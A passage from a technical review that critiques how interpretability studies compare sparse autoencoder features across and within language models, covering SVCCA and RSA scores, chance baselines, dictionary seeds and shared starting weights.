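1. They run the same text through both models and give each feature in one SAE its best match in the other by activation correlation. They use 30,000 tokens for Pythia models and 22,500 for Gemma models.
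2. They drop pairs with a correlation below 0.1.
3. They drop pairs if the five tokens on which a feature is most active include punctuation, a space, a line break or a padding marker.
4. They drop pairs whose features have none of these top tokens in common.
5. They drop pairs in which several features share one partner.
6. They score the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs with two measures, SVCCA and RSA.

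The filters usually leave 10–30% of the pairs, typically about 20%. For Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, whose SAEs have 32,768 features each, between 1,880 and 7,553 pairs remain, depending on the layers. Lan and colleagues expect only parts of the two feature spaces to match, so a high score applies only to the surviving pairs, not to the whole dictionaries.

Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) compares two matrices, X and Y, whose i-th rows are the two decoder vectors in pair i. It first keeps only the directions along which each matrix's rows vary most. It then finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly across the pairs. It repeats this for further sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average of the top correlations.

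Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of decoder vectors within each model. It then ranks the distances in each model and correlates the two rankings. Rotating either model's coordinates doesn't change the correlation.

### The reported scores

The highest scores come from middle layers. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA is 0.70, compared with 0.009 when features are paired at random. RSA is 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Lan and colleagues ran only ten random pairings for these two models, too few for a p-value below about 0.09, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. For layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, SVCCA is 0.3, with 7% of the pairs kept.

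Even a model and its own fine-tuned version don't have an RSA much higher than 0.195. For Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, the filters keep about half of the pairs, which have an SVCCA of 0.84 and an RSA of 0.25.

Lan and colleagues also tested groups of features related to a concept. They used GPT-4 to list keywords for concepts such as time and emotions, edited the lists by hand, and selected features with a keyword among their top tokens. They then shuffled the feature pairs within each group 1,000 times. The table shows some of the results from comparing layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. The last column is calculated from the number of feature pairs, N.

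| Models | Concept | Pairs (N) | SVCCA | SVCCA after shuffling | 0.8/√N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pythia | Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Pythia | Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Pythia | Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Gemma | Time | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Gemma | People and roles | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma | Countries | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

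All of these groups pass the test at the 0.05 level except Countries in the Gemma models, which has a p-value of 0.07. Every group also scores higher than random feature sets of the same size.

The groups are defined by words, so a high score may reflect how the models arrange words more than how they arrange concepts. Several features can also represent the same word. Of the 24 Pythia-70M features in the Emotions group, four have "free" among their top tokens and four have "pain". If the features for "pain" lie close together in both models, both scores rise even if the models arrange the emotions differently. Repetition probably also contributes to the highest RSA score among the Pythia groups, 0.76 for month names, because that group has 32 pairs for only 12 months.

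### How much of the space SVCCA compares

SVCCA appears to use very little of each feature space here. The shuffled scores in the table almost exactly match the average absolute correlation between two unrelated lists of N numbers, about 0.8/√N, as they would if SVCCA compared one fixed direction in each model. With more directions, SVCCA could fit its weighted sums to the noise and raise the shuffled scores. For 24 pairs, fitting two directions per model would give an average of about 0.24 after shuffling, and fitting twelve would produce at least one perfect correlation.

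The Countries result also fits this explanation. Two unrelated lists of 21 numbers have a correlation of at least 0.39, positive or negative, about 8% of the time, which is close to the reported p-value. An average over several directions would reach 0.39 by chance much less often.

If this reading is right, an SVCCA of 0.70 means that the strongest pattern of variation is similar in the two sets of decoder vectors, but it gives little information about the other directions. The RSA score, which uses the distances between all the vectors, is much lower.

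A score based on one direction could also change abruptly, because a few features can determine which direction is strongest. Lan and colleagues observed such changes, including a rise in SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35 for layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M when they dropped the pairs that shared partners. They also note that pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA of only 0.03.

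*SharedSAE* shows how much the random score can vary between studies. It trains one dictionary jointly on four models, so each feature has a decoder vector in every model. These vectors score 0.34 on SVCCA, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, and 0.31 on RSA, compared with 0.00. The dictionary has 32,768 features, so comparing single directions would give a shuffled score of about 0.01 or less. SVCCA scores from the two studies are therefore not on the same scale.

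### A coincidence on one token

Lan and colleagues' random-pairing baseline shows that the scores depend on which features are paired. But they shuffle the pairs only after selecting them, without repeating the search for the best match or the filtering, so the baseline can't show how many pairs would pass the filters if no features corresponded.

The number could be large. The Gemma comparisons use 22,500 tokens and 16,384 candidates. Suppose each feature is active on three tokens chosen at random, always with the same strength. The probability that two features share a token is about 9 in 22,500, so a given feature shares a token with about

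16,384 × 9 / 22,500 ≈ 6.6 candidates.

A feature's correlation with each candidate that shares a token with it is about 0.33. The probability that it shares a token with none of the candidates is about 0.1%, so nearly every feature has a best match of at least 0.33, above the cut-off of 0.1. The formula for chance maxima, which assumes no heavy tails, gives a best match of 0.03.

Two features pass the cut-off with a single shared token if each is active on at most nine tokens. The Pythia comparisons probably include many features this rare. The Pythia SAEs, trained by the research group EleutherAI, keep 16 of 32,768 features active on each token, so the average feature is active on about 15 of 30,000 tokens. Most features are probably active on fewer, because a minority of heavily used features raises the average.

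### What the shared-token filter repairs

The shared-token filter removes most of these coincidences if the top tokens and the correlations come from separate text, because unrelated features will seldom have a top token in common. If they come from the same passages, the filter doesn't help in the three-token example, because two features that coincide on the word "river" both have "river" among their top tokens and so pass. Lan and colleagues took both the top tokens and the correlations from OpenWebText but don't specify whether they used the same passages.

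If features were active on random tokens with equal strength, and one token in eight were punctuation or a line break, about half of the chance pairs in the example would pass the punctuation filter. After the filter for shared partners, roughly a quarter to a third of all features would still have a partner, at least as many as the study usually keeps. Real features don't behave this way, so this isn't an estimate of the true chance level. But it means that keeping 20% of the pairs is not, by itself, evidence that the features correspond.

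Even with separate text, the filter can't rule out the single-word matches that untrained networks may produce. It is more likely to keep these than matches between features for broad themes, because two features for the same theme may have different top words.

### How selection could affect SVCCA and RSA

Feature pairs that match by chance affect the number of pairs kept and the average activation correlation more directly than they affect SVCCA or RSA scores. The decoder vectors in these pairs may have nothing in common, so including them will usually lower the SVCCA and RSA scores. However, the way pairs are selected could raise those scores.

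Features paired by chance can have a high SVCCA score because of how often they are active. If two features are active on k₁ and k₂ tokens and have one of those tokens in common, their correlation is about 1/√(k₁k₂). The best chance partner for a rare feature therefore tends to be another rare feature. If the strongest direction in each dictionary separates rare features from common ones, SVCCA will be high for these chance pairs. Random pairing doesn't match features by how often they are active, so its score would still be close to zero. In an extreme case from Nanda's replication, described earlier, nearly all of the very rare features had the same encoder weights.

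Similarity between whole layers could also make two models' feature spaces look alike. A feature's decoder vector tends to point towards the activations of the tokens on which it is active. Suppose two features, one from each model, are each active on three tokens and share one. If the models represent tokens similarly, the decoder vectors will be partly aligned after a suitable rotation. Even arbitrary features could then be arranged similarly in the two models. This would be a real similarity between the models, but it wouldn't show that their SAEs had found the same features. Matching against SAEs with random directions would test for this effect.

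### A baseline that repeats the selection

A stricter baseline would run the entire procedure on mismatched text:

1. Keep one model's activations in order and exchange whole passages in the other's, so that the activations no longer correspond.
2. Find every feature's best match again.
3. Apply all the filters again. Both models' top tokens should be looked up in the first model's text, so that a coincidence on one token still counts as a shared token.
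4. Calculate SVCCA and RSA for the surviving pairs.
5. Repeat with many shuffles and compare the number of pairs, their average correlation and both scores with the real results.

No published study appears to have done this for Lan and colleagues' procedure. They suggest a stricter test of the concept groups for future work, comparing each group with an equal number of correlated pairs from the whole dictionary. That would show whether a concept group matches better than other selected pairs, but not how many pairs selection produces by chance.

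Some related work uses baselines that repeat the selection. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) searches within one model for the feature whose average activation differs most between two labelled groups, then repeats the search on 200 shuffles of the labels. The largest difference is 31.55 with the real labels. With shuffled labels, it averages 1.43 and never reaches 31.55. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which studies diffusion language models, uses a weaker baseline. It selects 50 features from each model and compares the average best match with the average of all 2,500 similarities. For unrelated features, the average of all pairs should be near zero, but the best of 50 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.1.

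Another option is to test on held-out data, as de Varda and colleagues did for neurons. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) do this for SAEs trained on the same model. They choose groups of features in advance or on separate data, then estimate how much of one group's activity corresponds to the other's. They treat documents, not tokens, as independent observations. Using this method on SAEs from different models would remove chance matches but not those caused by shared words.

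### SAEs on a randomised Pythia model

The control closest to a full baseline is a comparison with a randomised model. Lan and colleagues gave Pythia-70M random weights, except for its word vectors, trained SAEs on it, and matched them to SAEs trained on the original model, using the same filters and scores. On average, only about 1% of the pairs passed the filters, and SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, even between corresponding layers. The SAEs trained on the random model reconstructed its activations almost as well as those trained on the original model reconstructed theirs, so poor reconstruction doesn't explain the result.

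This control repeats the selection and includes the effect of shared text. It is good evidence that comparing a trained network with a random one doesn't automatically produce high scores. The random network kept its learned word vectors, which should have made matching easier, so the low scores are more convincing than they would be for a fully random network.

However, comparing this 1% with the 20% typical of the main results exaggerates the effect of training the model. Lan and colleagues trained the SAEs for this control on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for EleutherAI's. When they used their own SAEs on trained models, only 2–4% of the pairs survived, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 1%. They attribute the low percentages to the SAEs' shorter training.

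Chance matches may also be rarer in this control. These SAEs keep 32 features active on each token, and the comparison uses 40,000 tokens, so the average feature is active on about 39 tokens instead of 15. A single shared token therefore contributes less to the correlation. The 1% figure is not a reliable estimate of chance for the main Pythia results, and it is even less reliable for Gemma or Llama.

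The control also pairs a random network with a trained one, and the single-word features of two random networks could match each other better than a random and a trained network's do. Features of a random network can look as meaningful as those of a trained one. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers tested whether it could use the descriptions to tell when the right tokens were marked in a text. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models.

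In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each word's vector with a new random one every time the word appeared. The scores fell to near chance. A random network can therefore produce features that are easy to describe, as long as each word has a consistent vector. They suggest that such a network may preserve or even strengthen the sparse structure already present in text. Their experiments with small artificial datasets gave some support to both possibilities.

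The greater complexity of deep features in trained models did show up in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The results therefore show that being easy to describe is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, but they don't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

Two fully random networks may both have features for "pain" and "joy", but if their word vectors are independent, there is little reason for the decoder vectors of those features to have the same arrangement in both. High RSA across many different words would therefore be better evidence of shared learning than a high match rate. Testing this would require two networks with different random weights and word vectors.

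Such a test should also include larger models, because Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks were easier to tell apart by their descriptions in small models such as Pythia-70M than in Pythia-6.9B. Lan and colleagues ran only one randomised control, and it may therefore have used the model in which the difference is easiest to see.

### Scores for two SAEs on the same model

SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds provide an upper reference point for these scores. For two such SAEs on Pythia-70M, Lan and colleagues report an average SVCCA of 0.376 between corresponding layers. An SAE compared with itself scores 1, so the drop to 0.376 comes entirely from changing the SAE's seed.

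This skyline is well below the 0.70 for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but the Pythia comparison used the less-trained SAEs. The gap therefore means that SVCCA depends heavily on the SAEs, not that two Gemma models have more in common than Pythia-70M has with itself. The Gemma score should be compared with a skyline from SAEs of the same quality on one Gemma model.

Other comparisons between SAEs trained on the same model vary just as much. When Lan and colleagues compared their own Pythia-70M SAEs with EleutherAI's, they found some similarity in layers 1, 3 and 5 but almost none in layers 2 and 4. For two SAEs trained on a one-layer model of simple children's stories, the SVCCA score was 0.73. It rose to 0.94 after they removed features for full stops and padding, but removing features for seven other randomly chosen tokens had no effect.

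They suggest that punctuation features match poorly because a model can gather information about the preceding words at a punctuation mark. For example, two features may both be active at an exclamation mark, one because the preceding words mention a name and the other because they mention food. This is a plausible reason to drop these features. But the size of the change in score shows how much the score depends on the filter, so a baseline should apply the same filter to mismatched data.

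*SharedSAE* reports results for ordinary SAEs with far less filtering. It compares separately trained SAEs on four models with about a billion parameters, from different families and with different tokenisers. The median feature's activations have a correlation of 0.45 with those of its best match in another model, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs on the same Qwen3 model. Matching the raw coordinates of the models' activations instead of SAE features gives 0.14.

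The only filter on the SAE features is that both features in a pair must be active at least ten times. This largely rules out matches that rest on a single shared token, because such pairs then have a correlation of about 0.1 or less if their activations are equally strong. The 0.14 figure is a useful reference for matching without SAEs, but it is not a chance level for SAE features, which are much sparser.

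### Follow-up studies of Gemma-2 and of different languages

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, repeated the comparison of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They matched features one-to-one by repeatedly pairing the two most correlated features that were still unpaired. SVCCA peaked at 0.73 for layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, and RSA reached 0.22. Random pairings had average SVCCA scores between 0.005 and 0.034.

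These results show that a slightly different matching rule can reproduce the scores, but they add little evidence about chance. Son and colleagues conclude that even their weakest alignment, about 0.30, is too strong to arise by chance. However, they also shuffled the pairs after matching, so their comparison rules out only random pairing. They didn't test how much alignment the matching and filtering would produce on mismatched text.

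Son and colleagues also combined concept groups. In layer 10 of both models, Nature and People together had an SVCCA score of 0.63, compared with 0.17 after shuffling. For Country and People, in layer 10 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, the score was 0.03, below the shuffled average of 0.13. They suggest that the models are unlikely to group countries and people together during training, and so represent the combination differently.

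A simpler possible explanation is that SVCCA again compares only one direction per model. That direction might separate countries from people in one model and common words from rare ones in the other, which would put the score near zero even if most features had good partners. The reported p-value of 0.02 is also puzzling, because a score below the random average should have a high p-value in a test for unusually high similarity. The two combinations also come from different pairs of layers, so the difference in their scores may not be due to the concepts.

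Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose a comparison with a better baseline but report no results. They plan to train SAEs on separate models for different languages and run translations of the same sentences through them. They would match features one-to-one by their activations across sentences and score the match by the average correlation of the pairs.

One of their baselines shuffles the sentences for one model before matching. Because this breaks the link between translations and repeats the search, it would measure the chance level directly. That level could be substantial. For example, with 2,000 independent sentences and 10,000 features, the highest correlation expected by chance would be about 0.10, even without heavy tails.

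Another proposed baseline shuffles the order of the features before matching. This would not change the score, because the matching algorithm would find the same pairs in the new order. A third matches a model's features to a shuffled copy of themselves, which should give a perfect score. That would test whether the algorithm works, but it would not measure the score expected by chance.

Using different languages would also reduce, but not eliminate, the problem of shared words. Translations often contain the same numbers and similar punctuation, and long sentences tend to have long translations. Features in two untrained models could match across languages by responding to any of these. Shuffling sentences can't detect such matches, but comparing untrained models for the same languages would show how common they are.

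## SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds

Wang and colleagues matched two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model and found a mean best correlation of 0.806, so SAE training alone causes some disagreement. Researchers can study this disagreement by comparing decoder vectors directly, because two SAEs trained on the same model share coordinates.

### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP, or block of neurons, in Pythia-160M. Each SAE has 32,768 features and uses TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations on each token. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the random starting weights.

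The researchers matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one twice, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The two SAEs share 42% of their features. An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose worked, reports 53% for what appears to be the same experiment. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure is 30%.

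They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of features appear in only one of the nine. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other eight SAEs, only about 1% would appear in just one. Features therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are, which a single match rate does not show.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures how often each feature reappears across 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. It counts a feature as reappearing in another SAE if any decoder vector there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own decoder vector. On average, a feature reappears in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features are stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% are unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The matching rule ignores encoder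 vectors, so the 75% is not directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the share of matched features, while longer training increased it. The lower figure for Llama may therefore reflect its larger dictionary as well as the larger model.

### The best cosine among random directions

The formula for chance maxima puts the best cosine among M random directions in d dimensions at about √(2 ln M / d).

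| SAEs on | Dimensions | Features | Best chance cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.09 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 32,768 | 0.16 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 16,384 | 0.19 |

Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a probability below 1 in 10¹¹⁰ of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.7, and two dictionaries of 32,768 features form only about a billion pairs. Random directions would therefore practically never produce a match, so the match rates of 42% and 30% need no correction for this kind of chance.

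An average cosine, however, includes every feature, even those with no counterpart. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, compared TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M across three seeds and found a mean best cosine of at most 0.32. They ignored the sign of the cosine, which doubles the number of candidates and raises the best cosine expected by chance to about 0.20. Random directions would therefore score more than half the reported average. Fewer than 2% of the features met Paulo and Belrose's definition of shared.

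When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, about 35% of the surviving features were shared. But the penalty also eliminated most features, leaving about 1,700 of 16,384 at one sparsity setting. At that setting, the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller proportional increase than in the percentage shared.

The leftover pairs in a one-to-one matching can fall below the best cosine expected by chance. In one pair from Paulo and Belrose, one feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, the other responds to characters inside longer words, and their alignment is only 0.10.

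### Why decoder vectors cluster

Real decoder vectors cluster partly because SAE training minimises squared error, which pulls them towards the directions in which activations vary most. Features with related meanings may also point in similar directions, especially if a large SAE splits one broad feature into several narrow ones.

A covariance-matched null accounts for this uneven spread, which has roughly the same effect as reducing the number of dimensions. If 32,768 vectors in a 768-dimensional space behaved as though they filled only 180 dimensions, the best cosine expected by chance would rise from 0.16 to 0.33. Paulo and Belrose found an average alignment of 0.33 for features whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree. The best chance cosine would reach 0.7 only if the vectors behaved as though they filled about 32 dimensions.

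Jedryszek and Crook's measurements suggest much milder clustering. In the SAE with the fewest active features per token, the average absolute cosine between decoder vectors was 0.043, compared with 0.035 for random directions in 512 dimensions. Random vectors in about 340 dimensions would give the same average, and the best cosine expected by chance would be about 0.24 instead of 0.20. This increase matters when interpreting an average of 0.32, but not a cut-off of 0.7.

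However, small, tight clusters may not show up in an average. A feature in a group of near-duplicates could match the wrong member of the same group in another SAE at well above 0.7. Within-network matching, the test suggested earlier for image channels, would reveal such cases.

A null based on the covariance of the activations could set the chance level too high. An SAE needs features for weak directions as well as strong ones, so its decoder vectors may spread more evenly than the activations do. Using the covariance of the decoder vectors avoids this, but it counts the overall geometry that both SAEs learned as chance, even if that geometry is part of what they have in common.

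In Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, the very rare features that shared a common encoder vector had different decoder vectors. Such features could pass a test on encoder cosines alone, so the requirement that both encoder and decoder cosines reach 0.7 is a useful safeguard.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* repeated the comparison on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same SAE settings. At a wide range of cosine thresholds, a far smaller share of features was stable than in the trained GPT-2, even though many of the random model's features were easy to describe. Both SAEs were trained on the same random network, so both had access to any fixed word directions in its activations. Shared text and SAE training alone therefore do not explain the high stability of features in the trained GPT-2.

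### Reconstruction settles before the features do

An SAE can reach low reconstruction error without learning reproducible features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares each stability score with a random-dictionary null designed for that score. With limited compute and a stored set of activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the null. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in activations and function lagged behind.

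The paper also treats comparisons between pairs of SAEs as dependent. For example, nine SAEs form 36 pairs, but each SAE belongs to eight of them, so the pairs provide less information than 36 independent experiments would.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports results for SAEs trained on a small transformer that was itself trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the mean best decoder cosine kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random-dictionary null.

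That multiple implies a null of about 0.30, which is high because the model has only 128 dimensions. Even identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times that null. On Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, SAEs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the null, but the null is probably close to 0.1, so the mean cosine is only around 0.5. The larger model has the higher multiple but the lower similarity, so multiples of chance should not be compared across models of different widths.

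Training methods can also produce temporary agreement. When Liu restarted features that had stopped activating, the mean cosine similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below the level reached without restarts. The jump may have occurred because restarting pointed features in both SAEs toward the same poorly reconstructed inputs.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* examines how the amount of training data affects feature matching. It compares SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, limits the number of active features across a batch instead of on each token. The ReLU design keeps activations sparse with a penalty.

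| Training tokens | Shared, BatchTopK | Shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 5 million tokens, the matched BatchTopK features have a mean decoder cosine of 0.454, about five times the best chance cosine. A shared rate of 2% therefore means only that few pairs are close enough to pass the test, not that the dictionaries are unrelated.

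The encoder and decoder matchings also give the same partner for 66.6% of these features. A suitable null for this figure would keep the relation between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors, so the 1 in 16,384 expected from two independent random choices is the wrong comparison. Many SAEs begin with each encoder vector equal to its decoder vector, and two random dictionaries with that property would produce identical encoder and decoder matchings despite having no features in common.

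More training does not make every feature reproducible. In the GPT-2 experiments from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Disagreement over activation functions

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report average similarity instead of a match rate. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) is the mean absolute cosine similarity between decoder vectors matched one-to-one. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M score about 0.80. Chance would give at most about 0.16, so it doesn't explain most of this similarity.

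In one comparison, 83% of feature pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.58, and about 2% were below 0.195, which is close to the chance level. A language model also rated how similar the paired features' descriptions were, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs above 0.58 and 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58. A cosine similarity can therefore be two or three times the chance level even when the two features respond to different things.

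Features that are active more often are also more consistent across seeds. The mean cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common.

Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent of seven SAE designs, ahead of ReLU. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite on GPT-2, and so did *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The table shows some results from that last paper. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

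| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE is the most stable but reconstructs less of the activations. Reconstruction quality doesn't fully explain the differences in stability, because the JumpReLU SAE matches the best TopK SAE on explained variance but has a third as many unstable features.

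Comparing the scores with the random-direction null cannot settle the disagreement, because the null is the same for every design with the same number of features and dimensions. Differences in method may explain part of it. Song and colleagues selected the settings that gave each design its highest PW-MCC. Their ReLU SAEs also had many rare, inconsistent features, which lower an average over the whole dictionary. The matching method is a less likely cause, judging by *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which found the same ranking of designs on an image model whether features were matched by decoder vectors or by their activations across 50,000 images.

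Song and colleagues also tested the two designs on artificial data with known features. TopK recovered the true directions with a mean cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU. The ReLU score is barely above chance, because the test used only 16 directions in 8 dimensions, where one-to-one matching of random directions would average roughly 0.6. But the artificial features could take negative values, which a ReLU cannot output, so the test may have put that design at a disadvantage and is weak evidence about ReLU SAEs on language models.

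In another artificial test, Song and colleagues gave TopK SAEs 160 features to learn 80 true ones. The SAEs matched the true features at 0.95 but each other at 0.77, because each SAE used its spare features differently. This may help explain why larger dictionaries share a smaller proportion of their features.

### Unstable features in a shared region

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* presents evidence that two SAEs can learn different individual features but use them to represent the same part of the activation space. The unstable decoder vectors in each SAE occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of the unstable set in one SAE also account well for the unstable set in another.

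This overlap also needs a baseline. Unstable features fill about 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or 450 to 500, by the paper's measure of effective rank. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of any set of vectors. Clustering would increase the overlap further, since both SAEs are trained on the same activations. A comparison with random vectors of matching covariance would show how much of the overlap is specific to unstable features.

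A classifier provides better evidence that unstable features occupy a recognisable region. The researchers trained it to identify unstable features from their decoder vectors in one SAE, then applied it to another. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of its "unstable" labels that are correct, was 0.67 to 0.73 and nearly the same in the new SAE. Labelling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. But unstable features matter much less for reconstruction than stable ones.

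An artificial example shows how this could happen. It has 100 true features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of those features lie in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the SAEs. The researchers attribute this to different SAEs learning different directions within the plane.

That explanation seems incomplete. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, and 20 random directions in a plane would almost always include one within that angle of any given direction. If the SAEs had only learned different directions in the plane, nearly every feature would have reappeared. Many of the learned features must therefore have pointed partly outside the plane.

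### SAEs that start from the same weights

Shared starting weights can greatly inflate decoder cosines. Suppose each decoder vector ends training with a cosine of s to its starting direction, and the rest of its movement is unrelated in the two SAEs. The cosine between the two trained vectors is then about s². If s is 0.8, this cosine is 0.64, far above the 0.16 expected from random directions in 768 dimensions. If s is 0.84, it reaches the usual cut-off of 0.7.

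This is a realistic amount of movement. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs that were kept at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting weights, and these did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on several standard tests. Good performance therefore doesn't show that an SAE has moved far from its starting weights.

The problem may affect Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Members of DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, according to the pair's paper. Nikita Balagansky and colleagues used these SAEs in 2024 to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the positive results probably depend on the shared seed. Some agreement between neighbouring layers should be real, because information persists from one layer to the next. Repeating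 the match with SAEs trained from different seeds would show how much of the agreement is real.

A simple way to test whether two SAEs started from the same weights is to count the matched features that have the same position in both dictionaries. If the starting weights are independent, a one-to-one matching should contain about one such pair on average, whatever the size of the dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* lists three example matches, and two of them pair features with the same number (2782 and 1507), so those SAEs probably started from the same weights.

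Fixing the seed in a study of training data removes another source of variation, but the resulting match rates may overstate how well SAEs with independent starting weights agree. Pair 2782 has an alignment below 0.2 and different descriptions in the two SAEs, so its shared number may reflect little more than their identical starting weights.

### Why decoder cosines fail across models

Cosine similarity between decoder directions requires shared coordinates, which separately trained models lack. One model could represent a feature by a direction d and another by Rd, where R is a rotation of the whole space. If R is random, the cosine between d and Rd is close to zero even though the features are identical.

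A May 2026 LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, argues that models trained from different seeds differ by a rotation of their activations. The accompanying paper, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), studied nine Pythia-70M models and a small transformer trained on bracket matching. An SAE trained on one Pythia model usually failed to reconstruct another's activations. After a rotation fitted to align the two models' activations, the SAE explained 85–99% of the variance in the second model's activations. McCann found that the fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

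McCann also reports a mean best decoder cosine of 0.91–0.93 between the Pythia models before any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with random rotations, because even if two SAEs had learned identical features, a random rotation between them would leave each feature with a best cosine of only about 0.18 among 4,096 candidates in 512 dimensions.

Shared starting weights for the SAEs would explain the discrepancy. McCann trained the Pythia SAEs on only 65,536 tokens, which may have left their decoder vectors close to where they started. If each vector kept a cosine of 0.96 with the same starting direction, the vectors of two SAEs would have a cosine of about 0.92. McCann does not state how the SAEs were initialised, so this is only a likely explanation. Until someone rules it out, the 0.91–0.93 figure is not evidence of shared features.

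The post also presents high decoder cosines as the standard evidence that different models share features, citing Bricken and colleagues. But their comparison of two transformers used activation correlations instead.

The reconstruction results also need a baseline. On the small transformer, explained variance was 0.976 to 0.990 for the rotated activations and 0.94 to 0.98 for random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct almost anything with the right covariance, and most of the recovery after rotation could come from aligning the strongest directions.

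McCann's comparison of individual features, which applied one SAE to two Pythia models, is more informative. Before rotation, the features had almost no correlation between the models, averaging 0.01 to 0.08. After rotation, the average was 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, and 15–51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. This supports a partial correspondence between the models, but some of the correlation may come from their shared text.

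One could test the rotation hypothesis directly by training the SAEs from different starting weights and comparing their decoder vectors before and after applying R. If the models share features up to a random rotation, the mean best cosine should be near 0.18 before applying R and much higher afterward.

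## Whether matched SAE features have the same effect

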